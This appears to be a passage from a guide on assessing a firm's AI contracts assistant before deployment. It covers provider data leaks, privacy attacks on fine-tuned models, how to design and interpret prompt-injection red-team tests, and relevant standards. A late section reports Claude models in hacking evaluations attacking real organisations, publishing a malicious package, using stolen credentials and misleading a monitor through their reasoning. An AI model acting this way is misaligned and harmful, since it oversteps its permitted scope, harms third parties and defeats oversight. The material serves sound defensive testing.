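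Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that attackers were stealing data from three hosting companies, none of which knew about the thefts. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. They tried some of the stolen keys within hours.

Some of the stolen prompts carried a request for "zero data retention", meaning that the provider shouldn't routinely store the text after processing it. The setting can't stop an intruder who copies text as it arrives. Moore, quoted in Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, also argues that a privacy setting binds only the first company in the chain. Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* reports that Dragos mapped about 2,000 routes, hundreds of which passed through a system it couldn't identify.

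Other leaks involved no break-in. Resellers in one marketplace could keep customers' prompts just by turning on logging. One Chinese AI developer's systems opened the planted addresses from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two thirds of those marked as not to be collected or retained.

An opened web address is weaker evidence than a used key, because software may open addresses automatically. The Chinese developer MiniMax later said that its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests and visited some of them. It reported no sign that prompts or answers had reached third parties. The addresses went into its security logs, which would still break a promise not to retain data, but this is far less serious than a criminal trying out stolen keys.

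OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) supports the study's main finding. The company removed three providers, which it didn't name, and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, some of them only as a precaution. It found no breach of its own systems. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts* summarises what three hosting companies said had gone wrong:

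- At Together AI, an AI coding agent exposed a credential on GitHub, and an outsider used it to download stored prompts from June and July.
- At Phala, an attacker compromised a server that processed requests.
- At Novita, a routing mistake sent some customers' requests to MiniMax for more than five months.

Even with two million prompts, the study can't show how common such leaks are across the industry, because the researchers chose which services and routes to test. *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* notes that the results don't show that every provider leaks. The method probably undercounts leaks, since it misses anyone who copies a prompt but never touches the secrets in it. Dragos also has a commercial interest, as it sells software for supply-chain security and announced in September that it was buying two security firms to expand its platform (Dragos, 2026). However,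 the providers' own admissions make it hard to dismiss the study as marketing.

The manufacturing firm can use the same method on a small scale. It could add to the store a contract with an invented supplier that contains a unique web address and a key that raises an alarm when someone uses it. Employees would then ask the assistant about the contract, so that its text takes the same route as the text of real contracts. Before the test, the firm has to make sure that its mail and chat programs don't open the address to create previews. An alarm would show that someone or something had acted on the text, but several weeks without one would be only mild reassurance.

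### Membership inference and model inversion

A model fine-tuned on private records can also leak them. In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tries to find out whether it was in the model's training data. In model inversion, the attacker uses the model's output to reconstruct information from a record they don't have, such as a price. A closely related attack, training-data extraction, gets the model to repeat passages it has memorised. According to ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, one study found that attackers could extract gigabytes of training data from a range of models, including ChatGPT.

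Membership inference matters when presence in the training set is secret. If a clinic fine-tunes a model on the records of patients with one disease, confirming that a person's record was included reveals the diagnosis. Membership inference matters less for the contracts assistant, because a supplier already knows that it wrote to the firm. Inversion and extraction are more serious for that assistant because the old correspondence contains competitors' prices.

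The danger also depends on who can query the model. A supplier sees only the emails the assistant sends, while someone with the firm's API key could send the model thousands of carefully chosen questions. KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) reports that an employee of the AI company xAI exposed a key that gave access to at least 60 private models, some apparently fine-tuned on data from SpaceX and Tesla. The key still worked almost two months after a security company warned the employee. A firm should protect a fine-tuned model as carefully as the records it was trained on.

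#### Testing for membership inference

The 1,000 pairs of emails that the firm held out before fine-tuning are useful again here. The test compares them with 1,000 pairs from the training set. For each recorded reply x, made up of n tokens, the tester computes the average penalty

L(x) = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token | everything before it)

under both the original and the fine-tuned model. The score is

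s(x) = L_original(x) − L_fine-tuned(x).

This subtraction corrects for replies that any model could easily predict. Fine-tuning usually lowers the penalty most for the replies it was run on, so a high score suggests that a reply was in the training set.

Suppose the tester sets a threshold that only 10 of the 1,000 held-out replies exceed. If about 10 of the 1,000 training replies also exceed it, the attack does no better than guessing. If 150 do, an attacker who assumes that every reply above the threshold came from the training data will be right in 150 of 160 cases, or 94%. The attack's overall accuracy would be only (150 + 990) ÷ 2,000 = 57%, which looks harmless. Testers should therefore report how many training replies an attacker can identify with few false alarms, as well as the overall accuracy.

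This test needs the probability of each token, which some suppliers don't reveal for fine-tuned models. Without it, the firm can generate many replies to the same message and measure how closely they match the recorded one. This is a weaker test, and a good result is only weak evidence that the data is safe from an intruder who has the weights. Email threads can also distort the comparison, because a held-out message may quote one from the training set, so each thread should go entirely into one group or the other.

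#### Testing for model inversion

To test for inversion, the firm can give the model the supplier and product from training records, ask for the price, and count the correct answers, then repeat the test with held-out records. If the model gets 12% of the training prices right and 3% of the others, it has probably memorised some of them. If it gets 12% right in both sets, it has learned general price levels, which might also be useful to a competitor.

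The firm can also test for memorisation by planting a few invented prices in the training set before fine-tuning. Afterwards, for each planted price, it ranks 1,000 possible prices, including the planted one, by the probability the model gives them. A planted price has a 0.1% chance of ranking first by luck, provided nothing else makes it more likely than the alternatives. If the tests find memorised prices, the firm should fine-tune the original model again without any prices.

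### Evidence to demand from the AI supplier

Before launching the contracts assistant, the firm should ask its AI supplier for evidence about the exact service it will use. A certificate for another product cannot replace this evidence, and neither can a privacy setting that the supplier can redefine.

| Question | Evidence | If the supplier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Which companies receive the text? | A named list, with notice before it changes | Send no confidential text, or use a supplier that runs its own models |
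| What does it keep, and for how long? | Written terms for prompts, replies, training files, security logs and backups, including exceptions | Assume that it keeps everything |
| Who can read the text? | The staff roles with access, and proof that it logs their access | Replace names and prices before sending |
| Does it train on the text? | A contractual promise that covers prompts and uploaded files | Don't connect the contract store or upload the correspondence |
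| Who can query the fine-tuned model? | A list of accounts and keys, and a test showing that other customers can't reach it | Use the original model without fine-tuning |
| Has anyone independent tested the hosting? | A recent report with its scope, date and unresolved faults | Record the gap as a residual risk |
| What happens after a breach? | A deadline for telling the firm, and a promise to share logs | Keep full logs of everything sent, so the firm can work out what leaked |

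Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026) warns that an AI supplier's contract may not mention help with a forensic investigation. The firm should write to the supplier's security contact before an incident occurs. ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets* reports that when the security company Wiz found leaked credentials at leading AI companies, about half of its warnings got no reply or never arrived.

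A supplier may have good reason to withhold a full test report, because it could help an attacker. The supplier might instead let the firm's assessor read the report under a confidentiality agreement, or let the auditor confirm particular points. It has no comparable reason to withhold the names of the companies that receive the firm's text.

If the evidence doesn't arrive, the firm can send less confidential data. Its software could replace each price with a label such as "price 1" before the text leaves, then restore the figure in the finished draft. The AI supplier would never receive the prices, but the assistant could no longer answer questions that require calculations with them. The filters that some services offer for detecting secrets don't catch contract prices, because they look for known formats such as passwords and API keys, and a contract price looks like any other number.

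The firm could also run an open-weight model on its own machines. The cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list costs $6,950, and Dragos thinks self-hosting makes sense for most teams only for their most sensitive work. The firm would also take over the supplier's checks on model files and libraries. If neither option is practical and the supplier still won't say who receives the text, the owner should not let the assistant handle confidential contracts.

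## Designing the tests and reading their results

The manufacturing firm can learn from documents who stores its text. To find out whether a supplier's hostile email would work on the contracts assistant, it has to send the assistant some hostile emails, and it should decide beforehand what counts as a failure.

### From a threat to a test

One row of the firm's threat model covers a supplier who wants to learn competitors' prices. That isn't yet a test, because two testers could read it differently and reach opposite results. The firm should fix five things before anyone writes an attack:

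- Attacker: a supplier who uses a current AI model to write attacks and knows how the assistant works.
- Access: one verified email address, from which the attacker can send messages and attachments and read the replies.
- Attempts: 300, built from at least 30 different ideas.
- Success condition: any information from another supplier's contract leaves the firm, whether in a reply or in a web request.
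- Pass mark: no successes.

It is easy to underestimate what an attacker knows. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) follows an old principle of cryptography and assumes that the attacker knows the system's whole design. The firm should likewise give its testers the system prompt, since a real attacker may extract it.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends setting several numbers of attempts in the test plan and reporting the result at each, because testers who choose the number afterwards can stop where the result looks good.

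To check whether an attack succeeded, testers can put invented prices into a copy of the contract store and have software search all outgoing data for them. This is more reliable than asking another AI model to judge each attempt. Hofer and colleagues compared such a judge with software that checked what the agent had done. On one small open-weight model, the judge flagged every successful attack, but only 52.3% of those it flagged had worked. A person should still read some of the replies, because a search for prices will miss some leaks. For example, if a supplier asks whether its price is still the lowest and the assistant answers "no", the supplier learns that another price is lower.

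Testers also need to know that the attack is possible. AgentDojo, the benchmark that Hofer and colleagues used, checks whether an agent can carry out the attacker's action when its own user openly asks for it. Without that check, a tester may think an agent resisted an attack that it was simply unable to carry out. The firm can have an employee ask an unrestricted copy of the assistant to email one of the invented prices, and if the test doesn't record a success, the test is broken.

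### The model alone and the whole tool

Testing the model without the tool's safeguards shows how often it follows an outsider's instructions. This helps the firm choose between models, and the main Google DeepMind results on prompt injection come from this kind of test. Testing the whole tool with its safeguards on shows whether an attacker could harm the firm.

The firm needs to know both how often the model follows hostile instructions and whether any data leaks as a result. Suppose the model follows a hostile instruction in 60 of 300 attempts, but no prices leak because the assistant's account can read only one supplier's contract. The tool passes, but only because of that restriction, and an administrator who later widens the account's access will expose the firm. Testers can find such dependence by repeating the test with each safeguard switched off in turn.

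One direct request for each forbidden contract, sent from the assistant's account, is enough to check the account's permissions. These requests don't need hundreds of repetitions because an access control normally returns the same result until someone changes it, whereas a model may refuse a request 299 times and comply the next time.

### What 300 failed attacks establish

Suppose all 300 attacks on the model fail. If each had an independent chance p of success, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that to 5% gives

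p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

If none of 300 independent attack attempts succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is about 1%, because a tool with a higher rate would fail such a test at least 95% of the time. The rule of three approximates this bound by dividing 3 by the number of attempts.

An attacker can try more than once, however. At 1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

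1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

So 300 failed attacks don't rule out an attacker who would probably succeed within 100 emails. To bring that 63% down to 5%, the firm would need a clean result from

100 × ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 ≈ 5,840 attempts.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. After 520 failed attacks, the odds that the true success rate is 1% rather than 0.5% fall by a factor of about 14. The odds that it is 0.1% rather than 0.05% fall by a factor of only 1.3. Clean tests are therefore good evidence against common weaknesses but weak evidence against rare ones.

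This arithmetic is impossible if a supplier reports only "0%", so the firm should ask for the raw counts. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that this figure can't be interpreted without the number of attempts and the rounding rule. For example, no successes in 20 attempts would be consistent with a true rate of up to 14%. The paper also found that developers count different things. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, while an Anthropic result counted tasks, each with 30 attempts. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* describes hidden assumptions and poorly measured uncertainty as faults of common reporting methods.

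### Why real attempts are not independent

These formulas assume that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. Real attempts violate these assumptions in several ways, which cause errors in different directions.

Many attempts may be versions of one idea. Suppose the 300 attacks consist of 15 ideas in 20 wordings each, and the wordings of an idea tend to succeed or fail together. If they always do, the firm has made only 15 independent attempts, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 18%. This can happen even in very large tests. In the public competition with 272,000 attempts, Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of attack that worked across models and scenarios, and four of the five each came from a single participant.

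Attackers also learn from the target's responses. Wallace and colleagues compared an attacker that saw the response after every attempt with one that made the same number of separate attempts without feedback. The attacker with feedback succeeded more often, and its advantage grew with the number of attempts, so the formula understates the danger from such an attacker.

Estimating the risk of repeated attempts from the average success rate of a single attempt can overstate the danger, because some attacks are much harder than others. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tried five attacks on an agent built on a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports an average success rate of 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every attack had had an independent 57% chance each time, the average after 25 attempts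 would have been almost 100%. Some of the attacks evidently had little chance of succeeding however often CAISI repeated them.

Attacks with the same average success rate can differ in how many tasks they break over repeated runs. Hofer and colleagues tested attacks written for a single task and attacks meant to work on many tasks. Both types succeeded about 4.6% of the time against GPT-5, but over four runs the single-task attacks broke about 14% of the tasks and the general ones 30%. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the ranking of two jailbreak methods reversed by the 15th attempt. They used 100 attempts per target to estimate how much targets vary, then predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts. Their average error was 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler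 method. A firm could use their method to save testing time, though it assumes that attackers don't learn from earlier attempts.

The firm's report should therefore give the number of attack ideas as well as the number of attempts, and a separate result for each harm. CAISI's five attacks ranged from sending an innocuous email to stealing and deleting files, so readers would learn little about the theft from an average across all five.

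### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed test uses the same list of attack texts every time. It takes few resources to run and helps testers notice when an update has made the tool worse. But a developer may have trained the model on the list, and a real attacker won't keep to it.

In an adaptive test, the attacker revises each attack based on the tool's responses. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on the Claude agent using some of AgentDojo's office tasks, then tested them on other tasks. The strongest existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81%. The new attacks also worked in banking, travel and workplace-chat settings they weren't designed for. Kurakin and colleagues describe how adaptive attacks broke twelve published defences in 2025, raising success rates from nearly 0% to over 90%.

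A clean result is also more informative when the attacker is capable. Kaur gives the example of an attack campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems but only 10% of safe ones. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. With a fixed list of prompts that rarely work on any system, it would take about 4,400 failed prompts to lower the odds as much.

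#### The same defender against stronger attackers

Kurakin and colleagues' report for Google DeepMind, published in November 2026, shows how much test results depend on the attacker. The team ran the same 100 scenarios with attacking agents based on four different models. For two of the defending models, the table gives the share of scenarios in which each resisted 150 queries.

| Attacking model | Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted | Gemini 4 Argon resisted |
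|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 76% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 77% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 34% | 87% |

A tester who had only Gemini 3.8 Flash as an attacker would have given Gemini 4 Argon a perfect score after as many as 15,000 failed queries. By the rule of three, the success rate per query would be at most 0.02%. But the strongest attacker broke 13 scenarios with the same number of queries. The rule applies only to further attempts by the same attacker, so running more queries can't make up for using a weak attacker.

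A pass therefore goes out of date as attackers improve, even if nobody changes the tool. The firm should record which model wrote the attacks and when, and set a date to repeat the test. It should test sooner if a much stronger model becomes publicly available.

### Who should test

The people who built the assistant tend to test the attacks they designed it to stop, so the firm needs at least one tester who had no part in building it and knows how language models fail. A buyer from the purchasing department should help, because buyers know which unusual requests suppliers really make. An outside specialist is worth the cost for a tool that can move money or leak prices.

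Automated testers can try more attacks than people can and keep trying for longer. Wallace and colleagues' trained attacker found working attacks in more of the competition's scenarios than the human participants did. The firm can't assume that a tool it buys or downloads will be as good. Kurakin and colleagues found only one adaptive attacker with reproducible public code. It succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios, while their own attacker succeeded in 6 of the same 80.

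The model that writes the attacks may also refuse to write them. When Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5-mini as the attacker, about 47% of its outcomes were empty texts or refusals, and changing its instructions reduced this only to about 23%. A tool that counted these as attempts would make the target look safer than it is, so testers should read a sample of the attack texts.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends public competitions to see what other attacks dedicated people can find once a model resists the known ones. A single manufacturer can hardly run such a competition, but it can ask its AI supplier whether the model was tested in one.

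### Measuring usefulness as well

An assistant that refused every request would pass every attack test. *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026) acknowledges that such an agent could get the top score on one of its safety measures. Safeguards can make a tool refuse more requests, so *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) measured how well agents did harmless tasks before and after it added safety rules to their instructions.

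The firm could run 200 ordinary supplier emails through the assistant and have buyers mark which drafts they would send with at most small changes. The set should include harmless emails that resemble attacks, such as a supplier's request for a full list of its own prices. Testers should also check whether the assistant still answers the genuine question in a hostile email. If it stops replying whenever it detects an attack, someone could block its replies by adding a hostile sentence to a shared email thread.

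### When the test itself does harm

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. Each model had to find a piece of hidden information on a fictional target. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected. The instructions didn't say which systems were off limits.

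In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used stolen credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into an unrelated organisation's system and stopped once it concluded that the target was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

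In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. By September, the company had concluded that the models had also acted recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs of a real target, the model usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Testers therefore can't rely on the model to detect that a test has gone wrong.

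Outsiders may not notice an intrusion either. The two affected organisations that Anthropic first reached had not detected the intrusions. Anthropic later ran one of its monitors on the records, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

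Tests of a bare model carry extra risk because its usual safeguards are off. Anthropic calculated that the automated reviewer in its coding agent would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's.

An adaptive test uses an agent instructed to attack, and a test email could reach a real supplier, even though the firm isn't asking its assistant to hack anything. Most of the checks below follow the practices Anthropic requests of outside testers in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

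| What went wrong | Check for the firm's tests |
|---|---|
| Nobody had verified that the environment was closed | Allow connections only to the model's API; before every run, try to reach an outside website and mailbox from inside |
| A fictional target had a real company's name | Invent suppliers and use internet domains reserved for testing |
| The models received a false claim about internet access and no limits | Write limits as instructions, such as "do not contact any system outside this list" |
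| Models couldn't reach the intended target and looked elsewhere | Confirm that the target is running and the task is possible |
| Nobody watched the runs live | Monitor actions and network traffic; end the run at the first forbidden connection |

The tests should use an isolated copy of the contract store with no real prices in it. Because the test setup may differ from the live assistant, the firm should compare their settings before launch and repeat the permission checks on the live account. It should also delete the test accounts and documents, because an employee may otherwise quote an invented price to a supplier.

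### The decision on the contracts assistant

Suppose the firm tests two versions of its AI tool. The open version uses the model fine-tuned on old correspondence, reads every contract and sends its own replies. The restricted version uses the AI vendor's original model and reads only the contract with the supplier it is replying to. An employee must approve its replies, except for delivery dates, which software copies from the order record into a fixed message. The results below are invented.

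| Threat or task | Pass mark | Open version | Restricted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier seeks competitors' prices | No leaks in 300 adaptive attempts from 30 ideas | 9 leaks | No leaks; software denied direct requests for all 40 other contracts |
| Criminal seeks confirmation of new bank details | None sent in 100 attempts; employees stop all 20 faulty drafts | 6 sent | None sent without approval, but employees approved 5 of the 20 drafts |
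| Altered training emails | An explanation for every unusual concession | No explanation for 5 of 31 replies that accept 90-day terms | Doesn't use these emails |
| One supplier's document affects replies to another | None in 100 attempts | 3 | None |
| Intruder at the AI supplier | Named recipients, a deadline for reporting breaches and an independent report | No independent report | No independent report |
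| Flood of long messages | Spending stops at the daily limit | Stopped | Stopped |
| Ordinary emails | At least 160 of 200 drafts usable | 178 | 166 |

The firm refuses the open version. Nine leaks in 300 attempts is 3%. At that rate, if the attempts were independent, a supplier who sent 20 hostile emails would have about a 46% chance (1 − 0.97²⁰) of getting a price.

The restricted version produces 12 fewer usable drafts out of 200, which the purchasing director considers acceptable. All 300 attempts to steal prices from it failed, but this is only modest evidence by itself. The upper bound on the success rate is 1% if all the attempts were independent, but nearly 10% if only the 30 ideas behind them were. The 40 denied requests are stronger evidence, because the model can't reveal a contract that the software never gives it. Using the original model also removes the risk from the five unexplained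 replies and from any prices memorised in fine-tuning. A backdoor from pretraining is still possible, but it would have much less to exploit.

Two results still miss their pass marks. Employees approved a quarter of the faulty drafts about bank details, and a reminder to read more carefully is unlikely to fix that. The finance department agrees to phone a supplier on a number already on file before changing its bank details, so that a mistaken email can't redirect a payment. The firm also can't produce the missing report on the AI supplier's hosting. The director accepts that risk for six months, provided the software sends the AI supplier only the contract passages needed for each reply.

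The director signs an approval to deploy the restricted version until June 2027. The approval ends earlier if anyone changes the assistant's model, data or permissions, or if a price reaches the wrong supplier. Before the first real email arrives, an administrator switches the assistant off mid-task and confirms that it sends nothing more.

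## Standards and guidance that specify checks before deployment

The manufacturing firm set its own pass marks for the contracts assistant. If a large customer later asks whether it assessed the assistant properly, the firm will want to point to something more than its own judgement. Several published frameworks call for security checks before deployment, but they are different kinds of document. Suppose the customer asks whether the firm attacked the assistant with hostile emails before launch:

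- Testable requirements tell an organisation what it has to do. An assessor can ask for the test record and find that the firm either complied or didn't. ETSI's European standard EN 304 223 is the main example in AI security.
- Management system standards concern the process by which an organisation decides what to test. ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 belong here.
- Voluntary outcomes describe a result, such as documented evidence of a system's security, and let the organisation choose the method. NIST publishes most of these.
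- Advice explains threats and suggests measures. Nobody can pass or fail it.

None of these documents is a law, although a law or a contract can refer to one.

### ETSI EN 304 223

On 8 December 2025, ETSI adopted the standard that defines the roles of developer, system operator and data custodian. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it as a national standard and withdraw any that conflicted with it. Its 13 principles, each divided into numbered provisions, cover five phases of a system's life, from design to disposal. In ETSI's documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation.

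The most important provision for a deploying organisation is 5.2.5-2, under which system operators "shall conduct testing prior to the system being deployed", with support from developers. Developers have a separate duty to test whatever they release (5.2.5-1), but the AI supplier's own tests don't satisfy the operator's duty.

Those are the only two requirements among the six provisions on testing. Developers "should" share their findings with system operators (5.2.5-3), so an AI supplier could answer the firm's technical questions, withhold its own prompt injection results and still conform. Using independent testers is also a "should" (5.2.5-2.1). ETSI recommends testers with technical skills relevant to the AI system but doesn't define independence. A security engineer from another department might qualify, but a buyer from purchasing who can invent realistic supplier requests wouldn't.

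Developers and system operators also have to "re-run evaluations on released models that they intend on using" (5.2.3-3). The provision doesn't specify which evaluations. If it means the supplier's evaluations, a firm can repeat only those the supplier has published in enough detail. The provision makes more sense as a rule against relying on somebody else's score, in which case the firm's own attacks on the supplier's original model would satisfy it.

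Provision 5.2.4-2 of the standard requires developers to document where public training data came from, how they obtained it and how the model uses it, because they will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. The record should include at least each source, such as a page's web address, and the date and time of collection. If someone later reports that a web domain changed hands in March, the developer can use the record to find pages collected from it after that date, though the record won't expose a backdoor. The firm may never see this record, because the standard recommends, but does not require, that developers pass their documentation on.

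Developers "should" treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat the security tests (5.4.1-2), but this is only a recommendation and doesn't cover system operators. Two requirements partly fill the gap. Organisations must repeat their threat modelling when a setting is introduced or changed (5.1.3-1.1), and the duty to re-run evaluations also applies to a replacement model. An organisation that wants a clear rule still has to write its own, as the firm did when it made its approval lapse with any change to the model, data or permissions.

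#### Prompt injection is missing from the provisions

The standard's introduction lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that distinguish AI from other software, but the provisions never mention it. Provision 5.1.3-1, on threat modelling, gives data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference as examples of attacks to address. A firm could address those three, run some tests and launch its assistant without checking how it handles an email containing malicious instructions.

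A careful assessor could still object, because ETSI's Provision 5.1.2-2 requires developers and system operators to ensure that their systems can withstand adversarial attacks. ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs so that it produces errors or unintended outcomes. A hidden instruction in a supplier's attachment fits that definition.

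Taken literally, that requirement can't be met, because no model resists every injection. It can be met if "withstand" applies to the whole system. If the contracts assistant's account can't open other suppliers' contracts, the assistant can withstand a request for competitors' prices even when the model obeys it.

Provision 5.1.3-2 may help customers more. It requires developers to tell system operators about any threat they can't resolve, and system operators to tell their users. Prompt injection is such a threat, so on a plain reading, an AI supplier that conforms to the standard has to disclose it.

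The standard's definition of data poisoning also has a gap. It covers only malicious data in training datasets, so it excludes a false clause in the contract store or a planted note in an agent's memory. The standard does require checks on data and inputs more generally (5.2.1-4.1), but an assessor who works only from the definition could miss these two cases.

#### The contracts assistant measured against the standard

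The firm approved a restricted version of the assistant that uses the AI supplier's original model. It is still a developer as well as a system operator, because the developer role includes creating or adapting a system, and the firm built the software around the model. Measured against some of the provisions that matter most, its assessment looks like this:

| Provision | Strength | What the firm can show | What is missing |
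|---|---|---|---|
| Test before deployment (5.2.5-2) | Shall | Attempts, pass marks and results for two versions | Nothing, because the provision sets no minimum |
| Independent testers (5.2.5-2.1) | Should | A tester who had no part in building the assistant | An outside specialist, if the customer expects one |
| Grant only the permissions needed (5.1.2-6) | Shall | The software denied direct requests for all 40 other contracts | Nothing |
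| Due diligence on an external provider (5.1.2-7) | Shall | The AI supplier's written answers | An independent report on its hosting |
| Verify measures that support human oversight (5.1.4-3) | Shall | Employees approved 5 of 20 faulty drafts, so finance now phones suppliers | A test of the phone check |
| Treat major updates as new versions (5.4.1-2) | Should, for developers | The approval ends when the model changes | A promise that the AI supplier will announce changes |

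Under the provision on human oversight, an organisation that relies on people to catch errors must verify the technical measures that help them do it, so an untested approval button wouldn't be enough.

### From a British code to a European standard

The standard began as a code that the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published on 31 January 2025, after a consultation the previous summer. Long, Blythe and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe the code as voluntary. The UK government says the consultation led it to add a principle on the disposal of models and data, and to add data custodians to the list of roles.

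Respondents also wanted help applying the code. According to DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), the department commissioned an implementation guide from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect who co-leads OWASP's list of risks for language model applications. It planned to submit both documents to ETSI as the basis for a global standard and guide.

ETSI published the requirements as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025 and the guide in May. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* counts 72 trackable items under the specification's 13 principles. The European standard followed in December. The main practical change was that national bodies have to adopt a European standard and withdraw conflicting national standards.

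The British government promised to update its code to mirror ETSI's text. In January 2026, techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) still described that update as coming soon. An organisation choosing between the two should use the European standard, since the code is meant to follow it.

#### Who decides whether a system conforms?

How rigorously a "shall" provision is tested depends on what evidence the assessor will accept. One assessor might accept an afternoon of trying attack texts from a public list as "testing prior to the system being deployed", while another might demand hundreds of adaptive attempts. ETSI has left this question to a companion document on conformity assessment, TS 104 216, which it describes as guidance on how to evaluate and validate AI systems against the standard's provisions. The British news service Wired-Gov reported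 in January 2026 that the document was still in development.

Without an agreed assessment method, a supplier's statement that its product "conforms to EN 304 223" could be based on anything from an independent audit to a checklist its own staff filled in. The firm should ask who did the assessment, which provisions it covered and what evidence the assessor saw for each.

In January 2026, ETSI (2026) also announced TS 104 008, a method for automated and continuing conformity assessment, arguing that one-off audits are no longer enough for systems that keep changing. Some of the firm's checks would suit this approach. For example, software could try to open the 40 forbidden contracts every night and raise an alarm if it succeeded. Adaptive attacks by a strong model cost more, and people have to interpret the results, so the firm would probably still run those tests at intervals.

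### Management systems: ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001

The certificates that suppliers mention most often are based on standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security in general, and ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers the management of AI. Both require an organisation to define what its management system covers, assess the risks, choose controls, check that people apply them and correct what goes wrong. An accredited body can then audit the organisation and certify it.

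ISO/IEC 27001 has a control on security testing during development and acceptance, and ISO/IEC 42001 has one on verifying and validating AI systems. Both controls are relevant to a pre-deployment assessment, but an organisation selects controls according to its own risk assessment and can exclude one if it justifies the decision. Neither standard prescribes a prompt injection test or a success rate.

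An auditor who examined the contracts assistant under ISO/IEC 42001 might ask for the risk assessment, the test plan and the purchasing director's signed decision, and check that the firm had followed its own procedure. If the plan called for 20 attacks instead of 300 and the firm had given plausible reasons, the auditor could accept it. The certificate would be good evidence that the firm manages AI in an orderly way, but not that the assistant would stop a supplier from stealing a price.

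Certification still has value because many of the failures that an assessment has to prevent are organisational. For example, nobody reads a notice that a model has been withdrawn, or an administrator widens a permission without telling anyone. A management system assigns people the tasks that prevent such failures and checks that they do them. It combines well with the European standard, which supplies more specific requirements for AI. ETSI lists ISO/IEC 27001 among its references for threat modelling.

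When an AI supplier offers a certificate, the firm should read the scope statement first. A certificate might cover the supplier's offices and main data centre but not the service that handles the firm's prompts. For ISO/IEC 27001, the firm can also ask for the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the supplier selected and its reasons for any it left out.

### NIST's layers

NIST's guidance on AI security comes in three layers, from broad risks to individual controls. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed US departments and agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", so NIST's newer pages use "SI" for what its older documents call AI. Only the term has changed, and "SI" on these pages includes ordinary systems.

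#### The AI Risk Management Framework

The broadest guidance is NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework*, published in January 2023. It covers harm to individuals, organisations and society, so security is only one part of its scope. It groups outcomes under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. One outcome is that the organisation evaluates and documents the system's security and resilience. Another is that it explicitly decides whether development or deployment should proceed, which corresponds to the signed decision at the end of the firm's assessment.

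In July 2024, NIST added a profile that applies the framework to generative AI, such as language models. NIST and the profile's working group concentrated on pre-deployment testing, governance, content provenance and incident disclosure. The profile discusses data poisoning and prompt injection, so it suits the contracts assistant better than the original framework does.

NIST is revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). According to a notice that accompanies the framework, the White House told NIST in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of those instructions concerns security tests, so an organisation has little reason to wait for the new version before assessing its tools.

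#### The Cyber AI Profile

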